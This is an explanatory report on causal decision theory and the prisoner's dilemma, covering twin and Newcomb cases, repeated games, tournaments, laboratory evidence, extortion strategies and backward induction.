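# How causal decision theorists can reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

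## Why a causal decision theorist defects, and what could change that

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act does not influence. Such an agent defects in a single round of the game, even against an exact copy of itself. Two CDT agents can still reach cooperation if something in their situation makes the effects of cooperating, or of an earlier step that commits them to it, better than the alternative. Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists have described several arrangements that do this, including ordinary contracts and some methods available mainly to software.

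Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and the prison story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

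### The game in numbers

A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In this example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the players are Row and Column. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
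| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so if both players choose the dominant option, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Row can reason this way knowing only her own payoffs, without assuming that Column is rational.

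These numbers have to include everything a player cares about. Suppose they were only dollars, and Row valued each of Column's dollars at a fraction k of one of her own. She would then do better by cooperating with a defector if k were above 1/4 (5k against 1 + k), and with a cooperator if k were above 2/3 (3 + 3k against 5). A Row that generous is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and any decision theory can explain why she cooperates. The puzzle concerns players whose payoffs keep the order T, R, P, S even after their concern for each other is included.

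A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here; if both players cooperate, either can gain 2 by switching to defection.

When players move in sequence, a Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Suppose that after both have moved, Row can give up 1 to take 3 away from Column. Row defects and threatens to do this if Column defects too. Column then does better to cooperate, for 0, than to defect, for 1 − 3 = −2. Row gets 5 without having to carry out the threat, so neither player would gain by changing strategy. But if Column did defect, carrying out the threat would lose Row 1 and gain it nothing. The equilibrium is therefore not *subgame-perfect*, which requires that each player would still want to carry out their threats and promises when the time came. This stricter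 standard suits CDT agents because they choose each act for what it will cause from then on.

### How CDT evaluates the two acts

The expected utility of an act is an average over its possible outcomes, and each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the causal answer to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed to weight each state of the world by the probability of a conditional: if I were to do A, then S would obtain. Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea and made it public. In their version

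U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would obtain) × D(A and S),

where D measures how desirable the outcome is. They count a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts, as Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, reports, when it would obtain under one act if and only if it would obtain under the other. For such a state the weight is simply its unconditional probability.

Lewis reached the same verdicts in 1981 by a different construction. He put the causal information into the states themselves, as "dependency hypotheses". Each of these is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what the agent now does. An act's expected utility is then

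EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K),

with K running over the dependency hypotheses. Both acts get the same weights P(K), because the agent's present choice does not affect which hypothesis is true.

In the prisoner's dilemma the players choose in isolation, so Row has two hypotheses to consider: Column cooperates whatever I do, or Column defects whatever I do. Let p be her probability for the hypothesis that Column cooperates. Then

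- cooperating is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p,
- defecting is worth 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1.

Defecting has an expected payoff p + 1 higher than cooperating, where p is Row's probability that Column will cooperate. The difference ranges from 1, when she is sure that he will defect, to 2, when she is sure that he will cooperate, so defecting has the higher expected payoff whatever the value of p. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows that the same holds for any payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma order.

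### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Row and Column think in the same way, and both know it. They still choose once, without contact. Many people lose confidence in the dominance argument in this case, because it seems that either both players will cooperate or both will defect.

A CDT agent still defects. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival theory, reconstructs her reasoning: my action won't affect my twin's, so I should take whatever extra I can get given what my twin does. Altair explains why the twins' similarity doesn't change this, using a graph in which a common cause, such as shared brain structure or training, has one arrow to Row's decision and another to Column's. When Row uses CDT to evaluate an act, she treats it as an intervention and removes the arrow into her own decision. Supposing that she cooperates then gives her no information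 about what Column will do. She may be very confident that Column will cooperate, but she uses the same probability p for this whether she is evaluating cooperation or defection, so the expected payoff of defecting is still higher by p + 1.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on condition of which one expects the best outcome, whether or not the act causes it. Its weights are ordinary conditional probabilities. Write a for the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does, and b for the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating is worth 3a and defecting 4b + 1, so an EDT agent cooperates when

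3a > 4b + 1.

If a copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whichever choice the agent makes, then a is q and b is 1 − q. The condition becomes 3q > 5 − 4q, which holds when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With a perfect copy, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which favors cooperating, mentions an opponent who matches one's act 90% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the expected payoff against that opponent is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

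The twin case resembles Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, yet people who take both usually leave with only $1,000, while those who take just the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000.

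Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand. The payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. They also match Newcomb's problem, except that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction. Lewis argued that this difference is inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone have to believe the prediction; it is enough that there is some process whose result *could* warrant one. Running a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament is such a process, and the most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament.

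Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree even when the other prisoner is a poor replica. Lewis calculated that they disagree once the average estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. His formula assumes that the gain from taking the thousand is the same whatever the other prisoner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Both gains are large relative to the value of the other player's choice, so the threshold rises to 5/7. Lewis granted that if two players are too unlike, both theories lead to defection. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, likewise maintained that only some prisoners' dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb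 problems.

Lewis thought it rational to defect no matter how alike the two players are or how certain they are of deciding alike. He relied again on the dominance argument: your choice does not affect the other player's, and whatever they do, you are better off defecting. He later accused evidential theorists of an irrational policy of "managing the news", meaning acting to receive good news about matters outside their control. Altair's medical example illustrates this worry, which other causal theorists share. In it, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. An EDT agent may avoid cats because fondness for them is evidence of infection, even though avoiding them does not cure the infection.

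EDT agents who play against their copies get 3 each, while CDT agents get only 1. Causal theorists reply that the situation rewards irrationality, and that anyone who cooperated would have got even more by defecting. Leslie (1991) was not persuaded by this kind of reply. He argued that if a true double in another half of the universe is bound to throw a stone whenever I throw one, then my throw "quasi-causes" his, which is as good as causing it for practical purposes. Some evidential theorists reject the argument for cooperating. Ellery Eells held that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence her act would provide, so EDT also leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Others doubt that agents know their own beliefs and desires that well.

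The dispute is more than fifty years old, and this report does not need to settle it. Both camps agree that under CDT, similarity between the players is not a reason to cooperate.

### What would have to change

A CDT agent gives up an expected payoff of p + 1 by cooperating. Suppose that cooperating also has some further effect that defecting lacks, with an expected value of B. She then cooperates if B is greater than p + 1, which means more than 2 if she is sure the other player will cooperate and more than 1 if she is sure the other will defect. With these payoffs, the more confident she is that the other player will cooperate, the larger B must be for her to cooperate too.

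Row's act might also influence Column's move. A causal decision theorist then cooperates if 3a > 4b + 1, the same condition the evidential theorist uses, but a and b now measure how likely each of Row's acts is to result in Column cooperating. If Column sees Row's move and faithfully copies it, a is 1 and b is 0, so a CDT agent cooperates and gets 3 rather than defecting and getting 1.

The effect can also come from an earlier act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* contrasts an agent choosing a move against its copy with a programmer writing the algorithm that both copies will run. The programmer's decision causes both moves. Code that cooperates yields 3 and code that defects yields 1, so a programmer who fully accepts CDT has a causal reason to write code that cooperates. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist may think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box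 beforehand and still think it irrational to take one box when the time comes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on causal decision theory.

So a CDT agent cooperates only if cooperating, or an earlier act that fixes it, causes something worth more than the gain from defecting. That something can come about in a handful of ways, most of which appear in a survey by Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*:

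- **Others' later behaviour.** In repeated play a defection now can cost the partner's cooperation afterwards, and where word gets round it can cost other people's too.
- **The payoffs or the options.** A penalty of more than 2 on every defection makes cooperating the dominant act. Removing the option to defect does the job more bluntly.
- **What others can read.** If the other player can inspect a program, or a changed disposition, before responding to it, then the choice of that program or disposition influences the response.
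- **Doubt about which instance one is.** An agent that may be a simulation, run by the other player to find out what the real agent will do, has to allow that its choice causes the other player's move.

### What equilibrium analysis adds

In the bare prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent does better by defecting whatever the probability p that the other player cooperates. Under most arrangements that make cooperation possible, the agent's best choice depends on p. Suppose an outside party fines anyone who defects on a cooperator 3 units, which lowers T from 5 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Cooperating is still worth 3p, but defecting is now worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so a CDT agent cooperates only if p is at least 1/2, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2. Because R now exceeds T, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together or leave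 each other to catch hares.

CDT determines what Row should do given p, but not what p should be. Suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability 0.8, while Column thinks Row will cooperate with probability 0.2. Row then cooperates and gets 0, Column defects and gets 2, and neither has made a mistake by CDT's standard. This can't happen in a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best response to what the other player actually does, so the expectations behind both strategies are correct. The fined game has two equilibria without randomising, mutual cooperation at 3 each and mutual defection at 1 each, and a third in which each player cooperates with probability 1/2. Against a partner who randomises this way, both acts are worth 1.5, so a CDT agent has no reason to randomise in that proportion or any other. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, found such equilibria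 strange because, by expected-utility reasoning, any move the mixture might produce is as rational as the mixture itself.

Some causal theorists have tried to get closer to equilibrium within decision theory by looking for an option that is *self-ratifying*, meaning that it still has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it. In the original twin dilemma, only defection is self-ratifying, because a player who supposes that she cooperates expects her twin to cooperate too, and would then get 5 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating. In the fined game, both options are self-ratifying. If she supposes that she cooperates, she expects her twin to cooperate, so cooperating would get her 3 and defecting 2. If she supposes that she defects, she expects her twin to defect, so defecting would get her 1 and cooperating 0. How to choose among several self-ratifying options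 is an open problem for the theory. Two exact copies could therefore both defect despite the fine, each correctly expecting the other to do so.

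## Repeated play with the same partner and no known end

Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is the same chance, δ, of another. Row's move still has no influence on Column's move in the same round, so defecting still gains her p + 1 in that round. But Column sees her move before he makes his next one. If his next move depends on what he saw, her current move is one of its causes, and a CDT agent has to consider that effect when she chooses.

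The single game had two dependency hypotheses, in Lewis's sense, one for each move Column could make. In the repeated game, each hypothesis about Column is a complete strategy, a rule that fixes his move after every possible history of play. One such rule is "Column always defects". Another is "Column copies my last move", and if that one is true, Row's cooperation in this round causes Column to cooperate in the next. Row's choice can therefore affect Column's later moves, even though it does not affect which rule he follows.

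The number δ can also reflect impatience, as the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reading differs little mathematically from treating δ as the chance of another round. If the game continues with probability 0.9, and Row cares about each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, her δ is 0.81. A payoff of x in every round, including this one, is then worth x/(1 − δ) in total. Because δ never changes, the players never know that a round is the last. If they did, they could reason backwards from it, and cooperation might fail.

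### How much future it takes

Suppose first that Row is sure Column plays *grim trigger*: he cooperates until she defects once, then defects for ever. If she always cooperates, she gets R in every round. If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every later round, since her best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. She does at least as well by cooperating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

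With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 1/2. Defecting gains a player 2 today and loses her 2 in each later round. At δ = 1/2 there is on average one later round, so the expected gain and loss are equal.

*Tit for tat* is a milder strategy. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. If Column plays this way, Row can win back his cooperation after a defection by cooperating once while he defects. That gives her a new option, which is to alternate. She defects for 5, cooperates for 0 while he retaliates, defects for 5 again, and so on. Alternating is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), so steady cooperation is at least as good if

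δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Under tit for tat, Column responds only to Row's last move, so Row has three plans to compare: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate. Permanent defection earns Row the same against tit for tat as against grim trigger, and δ = 1/2 is enough to deter it. Deterring alternation requires a higher δ. The table gives Row's expected totals.

| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate (against tit for tat) |
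|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 5.43 | 5.49 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

At δ = 0.6, a CDT agent cooperates with a partner who would never forgive a defection, but exploits a partner who would forgive one. At δ = 0.3, she defects against both, because future rounds count too little for either partner's punishment to deter her.

### Whether the punishment is credible

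If δ is at least 1/2, two players using grim trigger are in a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect if each player treats their own defection as a trigger too. Once both expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating, so each is willing to carry out the punishment.

Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3, but their threats to retaliate are not credible. If Row defects once, Column retaliates, and both go on copying each other, Column gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If he lets the defection pass, Row copies his cooperation and he gets 3 in every round. Row faced the same comparison when she considered alternating, so Column prefers to let it pass whenever δ is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 he is indifferent, but tit for tat still fails after a round in which both defected. It then leads to mutual defection for ever, and either player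 would do better by cooperating once to break the deadlock. With these payoffs, tit for tat is therefore not subgame-perfect at any δ.

A CDT agent can still have good reason to cooperate with someone who plays tit for tat out of habit, or because a program makes his moves. But if all she knows is that her partner is a patient CDT agent who believes she plays tit for tat, she cannot infer that he will retaliate.

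### Many equilibria

Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*. If the players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that is feasible and individually rational can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A pair is feasible if some pattern of moves produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least the payoff they can guarantee themselves, which here is 1, by always defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published 2018) cites Friedman (1971) and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) for the theorem.

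An average payoff of 3 each meets both conditions. So does the pattern in which Row defects every fourth round and Column always cooperates, which gives Row an average of 3.5 and Column 2.25. Column accepts this because otherwise both players would defect forever.

A payoff of 1 each also meets both conditions, and permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every δ. If Row is sure that Column will always defect, she believes her moves can't change his later ones, so she treats every round as a single prisoner's dilemma and defects. If Column is equally sure that Row will always defect, he does the same, and both beliefs turn out to be true. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient CDT agents can cooperate, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect cooperation.

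### When cooperation is worth trying

Suppose Row thinks Column plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. She is choosing between the same two strategies. If he always defects, starting with cooperation costs her 1, because she gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and both defect from then on. If he plays grim trigger, cooperating gains her (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) over the whole game. Weighing the two, she should start by cooperating if

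q ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 1/2, she has to be certain that he will reciprocate. At 0.6 she needs q to be at least 1/2, at 0.75 at least 1/5, and at 0.9 only about 1/17. She needs less confidence in him when the game is likely to last longer, because by starting with cooperation she risks losing 1 once and may gain 2 in many later rounds.

This is an ordinary CDT calculation, but it needs a value for q. *Risk dominance*, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced for choosing between equilibria, supplies one by convention. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either of the two. With q at 1/2, cooperation is risk-dominant when

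δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S) = 0.6.

Unlike the threshold of 1/2 for grim trigger, this one depends on S, the payoff of someone who cooperates with a defector. That makes sense because an agent who is unsure of her partner risks receiving S. But CDT does not require her to assign equal probabilities, and if she has evidence about how people play, she should use it.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen programs competed in the first tournament and more than sixty in the second. Entrants in the second knew the results of the first, and the continuation probability was 0.99654. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat won both tournaments.

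According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it answers a defection at once, it resumes cooperating when the other player does, and it is easy to predict. The first property mattered a great deal, as the top eight places went to the eight entries that were never the first to defect. This is not surprising with δ so high. If the only possible partners were grim-trigger players and permanent defectors, starting with cooperation would be the better choice as long as at least about 1 in 570 partners played grim trigger.

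Later work suggests that tit for tat's victory depended on the particular tournament. Rapoport and colleagues divided Axelrod's original entries into groups, with a final among the group winners, and found that the programs Axelrod had ranked second and sixth did considerably better than tit for tat. Anniversary tournaments in 2004 and 2005 included one event that closely followed Axelrod's design, and tit for tat finished fourteenth out of fifty. The designer of one of the two highest-scoring programs had guessed which strategies others would submit. His program played tit for tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to the best reply. A CDT agent would do something close to this. It would assign probabilities to the partner's possible strategies, update them on the partner's moves, and choose accordingly. The program scored well because the designer guessed well, and the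 same agent might have needed a different strategy against other entrants, so the tournament results don't establish which expectation a CDT agent should start with.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments provide more direct evidence about human partners. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play for money. After each round, the game continued with probability δ, which was either 1/2 or 3/4, and after each game the players changed partners. Each student played between 23 and 77 games under the same conditions, so they had time to learn. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48 depending on the session. The table compares the two thresholds with the share of players who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

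| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Lowest δ at which cooperation is risk-dominant | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| Cooperation at δ = 3/4 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium with R = 32 and δ = 1/2, and it nearly disappeared as players gained experience. In games that began within the first ten rounds of a session, 29% of players opened with cooperation, compared with 5.5% in games that began after more than a hundred rounds. Cooperation also declined with experience, from 31% to 22%, where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. It rose from 47% to 71% where it was risk-dominant, but in three of those nine sessions fewer players cooperated in the last game than in the first. R = 48 and δ = 3/4 was the only combination in which every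 session reached high cooperation.

In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers and found much the same. By the seventh game, 56% of players opened with cooperation where it was risk-dominant, compared with 16% where it was not. Papers that one or both of them had co-written supplied 73% of the subjects, but they report that the main results hold in other researchers' data. Players responded much more strongly to δ once they had experience. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan let people play only one repeated game at each δ, against a programmed opponent, and cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as δ went from 0.105 to 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that by the fifteenth game the same change in δ would have raised cooperation from about 20% to about 81%.

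This is roughly how people would play if they reasoned about effects but were unsure of each other. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so, even though their next partner was usually someone else, which suggests they were revising something like q. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that the survey describes, players chose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more when the game might continue, and few cooperated in a last round even when they knew their partner was cooperating.

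Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey gives estimates. So the simple choice between grim trigger and always defecting, which underlies the 0.6 threshold, is not too far from the choice people face in these experiments. It is still a rough guide, because in some treatments most people defected even though cooperation was risk-dominant.

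### Mistakes

So far, each player has made the move they intended and read the other's move correctly. Tit for tat works badly when players make either kind of mistake. In the run below, both players use tit for tat, and Row defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| Column | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Row's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
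| Column's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Column defects in round 4 in response to Row's slip, while Row cooperates because he cooperated in round 3. In round 5 she defects in response to his defection, and he cooperates. They keep alternating, averaging 2.5 each per round, until another error occurs. That error restores mutual cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates instead, but leaves both defecting if the player due to cooperate defects. Over a long game with any constant error rate above 0 and below 1/2, each averages (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25. A misread move starts the same cycle, since Column retaliates if he mistakes Row's cooperation for defection. Two grim-trigger players do worse, because a single slip leaves both with 1 per round from then on.

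Errors also weaken the reason to cooperate. Suppose Column means to copy Row's last move but does the opposite 10% of the time. If Row has been cooperating, she expects him to cooperate with probability 0.9, so defecting gains her 1.9 now. But it also lowers the chance that he cooperates next round from 0.9 to 0.1, which reduces her expected payoff in that round by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if she goes back to cooperating. The δ she needs for steady cooperation therefore rises from 2/3 to 1.9/2.4, or about 0.79. With a 20% error rate, it reaches 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough.

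One repair is to forgive some defections at random. A player of *generous tit for tat* always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates after a defection with probability g. Forgiving too often invites exploitation. If Row defects once and then returns to cooperating, she gains 2, and with probability 1 − g she loses 3 in the next round. For a very patient Row, this is unprofitable only if g is at most 1/3. Permanent defection would earn her an average of 1 + 4g a round, which is no better than 3 if g is at most 1/2. Both conditions must hold, so g can be at most 1/3. Molander published the general formula for this limit in 1985: min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints yields 1/3. When g is 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before a player forgives one. The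 limit is lower for less patient players, and at δ = 0.8 it is 1/6.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* can also restore cooperation after a mistake. A player who uses it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. After Row defects by mistake, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperating because their moves matched. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolving populations of error-prone strategies, 90% of the runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to this one dominated more than 90% of those. But it is a weak deterrent with the payoffs used here. Row can gain 2 by defecting and lose only 2 in the next round, when both defect and she gets 1 instead of 3, so any discounting makes the defection worthwhile. If T were 4.5 instead of 5, a δ of 0.75 would be enough to deter her. Few people in the laboratory data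 play this way.

Paying closer attention to the other player also helps. Donninger ran a tournament in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered, and tit for tat came sixth of 21. Two versions of a program called Downing were among the entries that beat it. Downing estimates how far the opponent's moves respond to its own and chooses on that basis. It had finished near the bottom third in Axelrod's error-free tournaments. A CDT agent most needs to know how far the other player's moves respond to her own, though she may lose a good deal of cooperation while finding out.

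### Extortion

Repetition can also work to one player's advantage. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies with which one player can impose a fixed relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the other does. Suppose Column wants his average gain above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, to be three times Row's. He can achieve this by cooperating with the following probabilities, which depend only on the last round:

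- 11/13 if both cooperated,
- 1/2 if he cooperated and Row defected,
- 7/26 if he defected and Row cooperated,
- 0 if both defected.

The proof uses the fact that any weighted sum of the two long-run averages and a constant can be written as a ratio of determinants. In the numerator's matrix, one column depends only on Column's four probabilities, and another contains the same weighted sum of the payoffs in each of the four possible outcomes. If Column chooses his probabilities so that these two columns are proportional, the determinant is zero, and so is the weighted sum of the averages. Press and Dyson therefore called such strategies *zero-determinant*. A longer memory does not help Row escape, because for any strategy that uses one, some strategy that looks back only a single round gives both players the same scores.

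If Row always defects, Column soon does too, and both average 1. If she always cooperates, he cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so she averages about 1.91 and he averages about 3.73. Anything she does to raise her average raises his by three times as much. Always cooperating gives her the highest average she can get, so a patient CDT agent who is sure that Column's strategy is fixed will do it. She gets about 0.91 more per round than she would by always defecting, but about 1.09 less than she would if both always cooperated.

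Her position improves if Column might change his strategy. Refusing to cooperate hurts them both, but it may cause him to lower his demand. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A CDT agent refuses only if she expects to gain more from better terms than she loses in the meantime. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies. Its extortion factor is 1, so a player who uses it ensures that both players get the same long-run average payoff.

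Extortioners do badly against each other. Neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so two of them end up with 1 each. This limits how far the strategy can spread in a population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues against their evolutionary success, and adds that any advantage from recognising other players would be short-lived, since opponents would evolve to counteract it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations in which Hilbe and colleagues found that such strategies almost vanished once a population had more than ten members. Neither result helps an agent who has only one partner and cannot leave.

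### Newcomb's problem, repeated

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) applied the theory of repeated games to Lewis's comparison of the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem, in which taking only the opaque box corresponds to cooperating. He concluded that one should take both boxes if the problem arises once, and only the opaque box if it recurs indefinitely. He thought that Nozick's description doesn't specify whether the problem recurs, and that this explains why each answer has seemed obvious to some people.

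An agent can have a causal reason to take one box if the predictor bases each prediction on what she did last time. Taking both boxes today gains her $1,000 but causes the opaque box to be empty next time, if there is a next time, which costs her $1,000,000. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she should take one box as long as δ is at least 0.001. The threshold is the same if taking both boxes once would make the predictor leave the opaque box empty for ever.

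Woodward, in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects the comparison on which Schmidt-Petri builds. But the causal case for one-boxing depends only on the agent's choices affecting later predictions, not on that comparison. If the predictor made all its predictions from a single brain scan before the first round, a CDT agent would take both boxes every time, despite the repetition.

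Schmidt-Petri also argued that because the payoffs are symmetric, two payoff-maximising players will behave alike, so an accurate predictor is unsurprising and need not be supernatural. This does not follow for the repeated game, because some of its many equilibria are asymmetric and two players with the same payoffs can start with different expectations of each other. An agent who expects the opaque box to be empty in every round, whatever she does, still has a causal reason to take both boxes.

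## Repeated play with a known last round

Now suppose that Row and Column will play exactly ten rounds, and both know it. By *backward induction*, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, two rational players defect in every round. They do so even though a defection in round 1 can still bring retaliation in round 2. Each gets 10, when ten rounds of cooperation would have given them 30 each.

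### The argument and its assumptions

No rounds follow round 10, so it is a single prisoner's dilemma and both players defect. In round 9, each can work out that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9. Cooperating in round 9 therefore lowers a player's payoff by p + 1 and brings no later benefit, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and each earlier round, back to round 1. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both to defect in every round, after every possible history.

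Even if threats need not be credible, the players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. To see why, take the last round in which anyone cooperates. A player who cooperates there could instead defect from that round on. This raises their payoff by at least 1 in that round and does not lower it later, because the other player already defects in all later rounds and has no harsher response.

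Backward induction works only if both players know when the game ends and that both are rational, know that the other knows this, and so on without limit. This is called *common knowledge*. They must also keep believing in each other's rationality whatever happens in the game. In round 9, Row has to expect a defection in round 10 even if both players cooperated in all eight earlier rounds, which rational players would supposedly never do.

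The players don't need to know exactly which round is the last, though. A commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough, because they can start the induction there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this observation to Kavka and Carroll. For example, a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve a customer more than 10¹² times. Becker and Cudd pointed out that the induction also works without a limit if the players know the chance of another round at every stage, and that chance eventually becomes and stays too low for cooperation to be worthwhile. Neither argument applies to the game in the previous section, because δ never changes. Real partnerships are harder to classify, because the shopkeeper and the customer know that they won't trade forever, but neither can name the day on which cooperation stops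 being worthwhile, let alone be sure that the other has named the same day.

### After an unexpected move

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, objected that players who start out rational are not entitled to assume that they will still believe in each other's rationality later. Sugden (1991) explained the difficulty with a short version of Robert Rosenthal's *centipede* game. Player A can stop at once, leaving both with nothing, or pay £1 so that B receives £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that A receives £10. If B pays, A gets one last chance to pay £1 so that B receives another £10. A would gain nothing from this last payment, so B expects A to refuse it. B would therefore stop with £10 rather than pay and end with £9. A foresees this and stops at once, although if each had paid once, both would have ended with £9.

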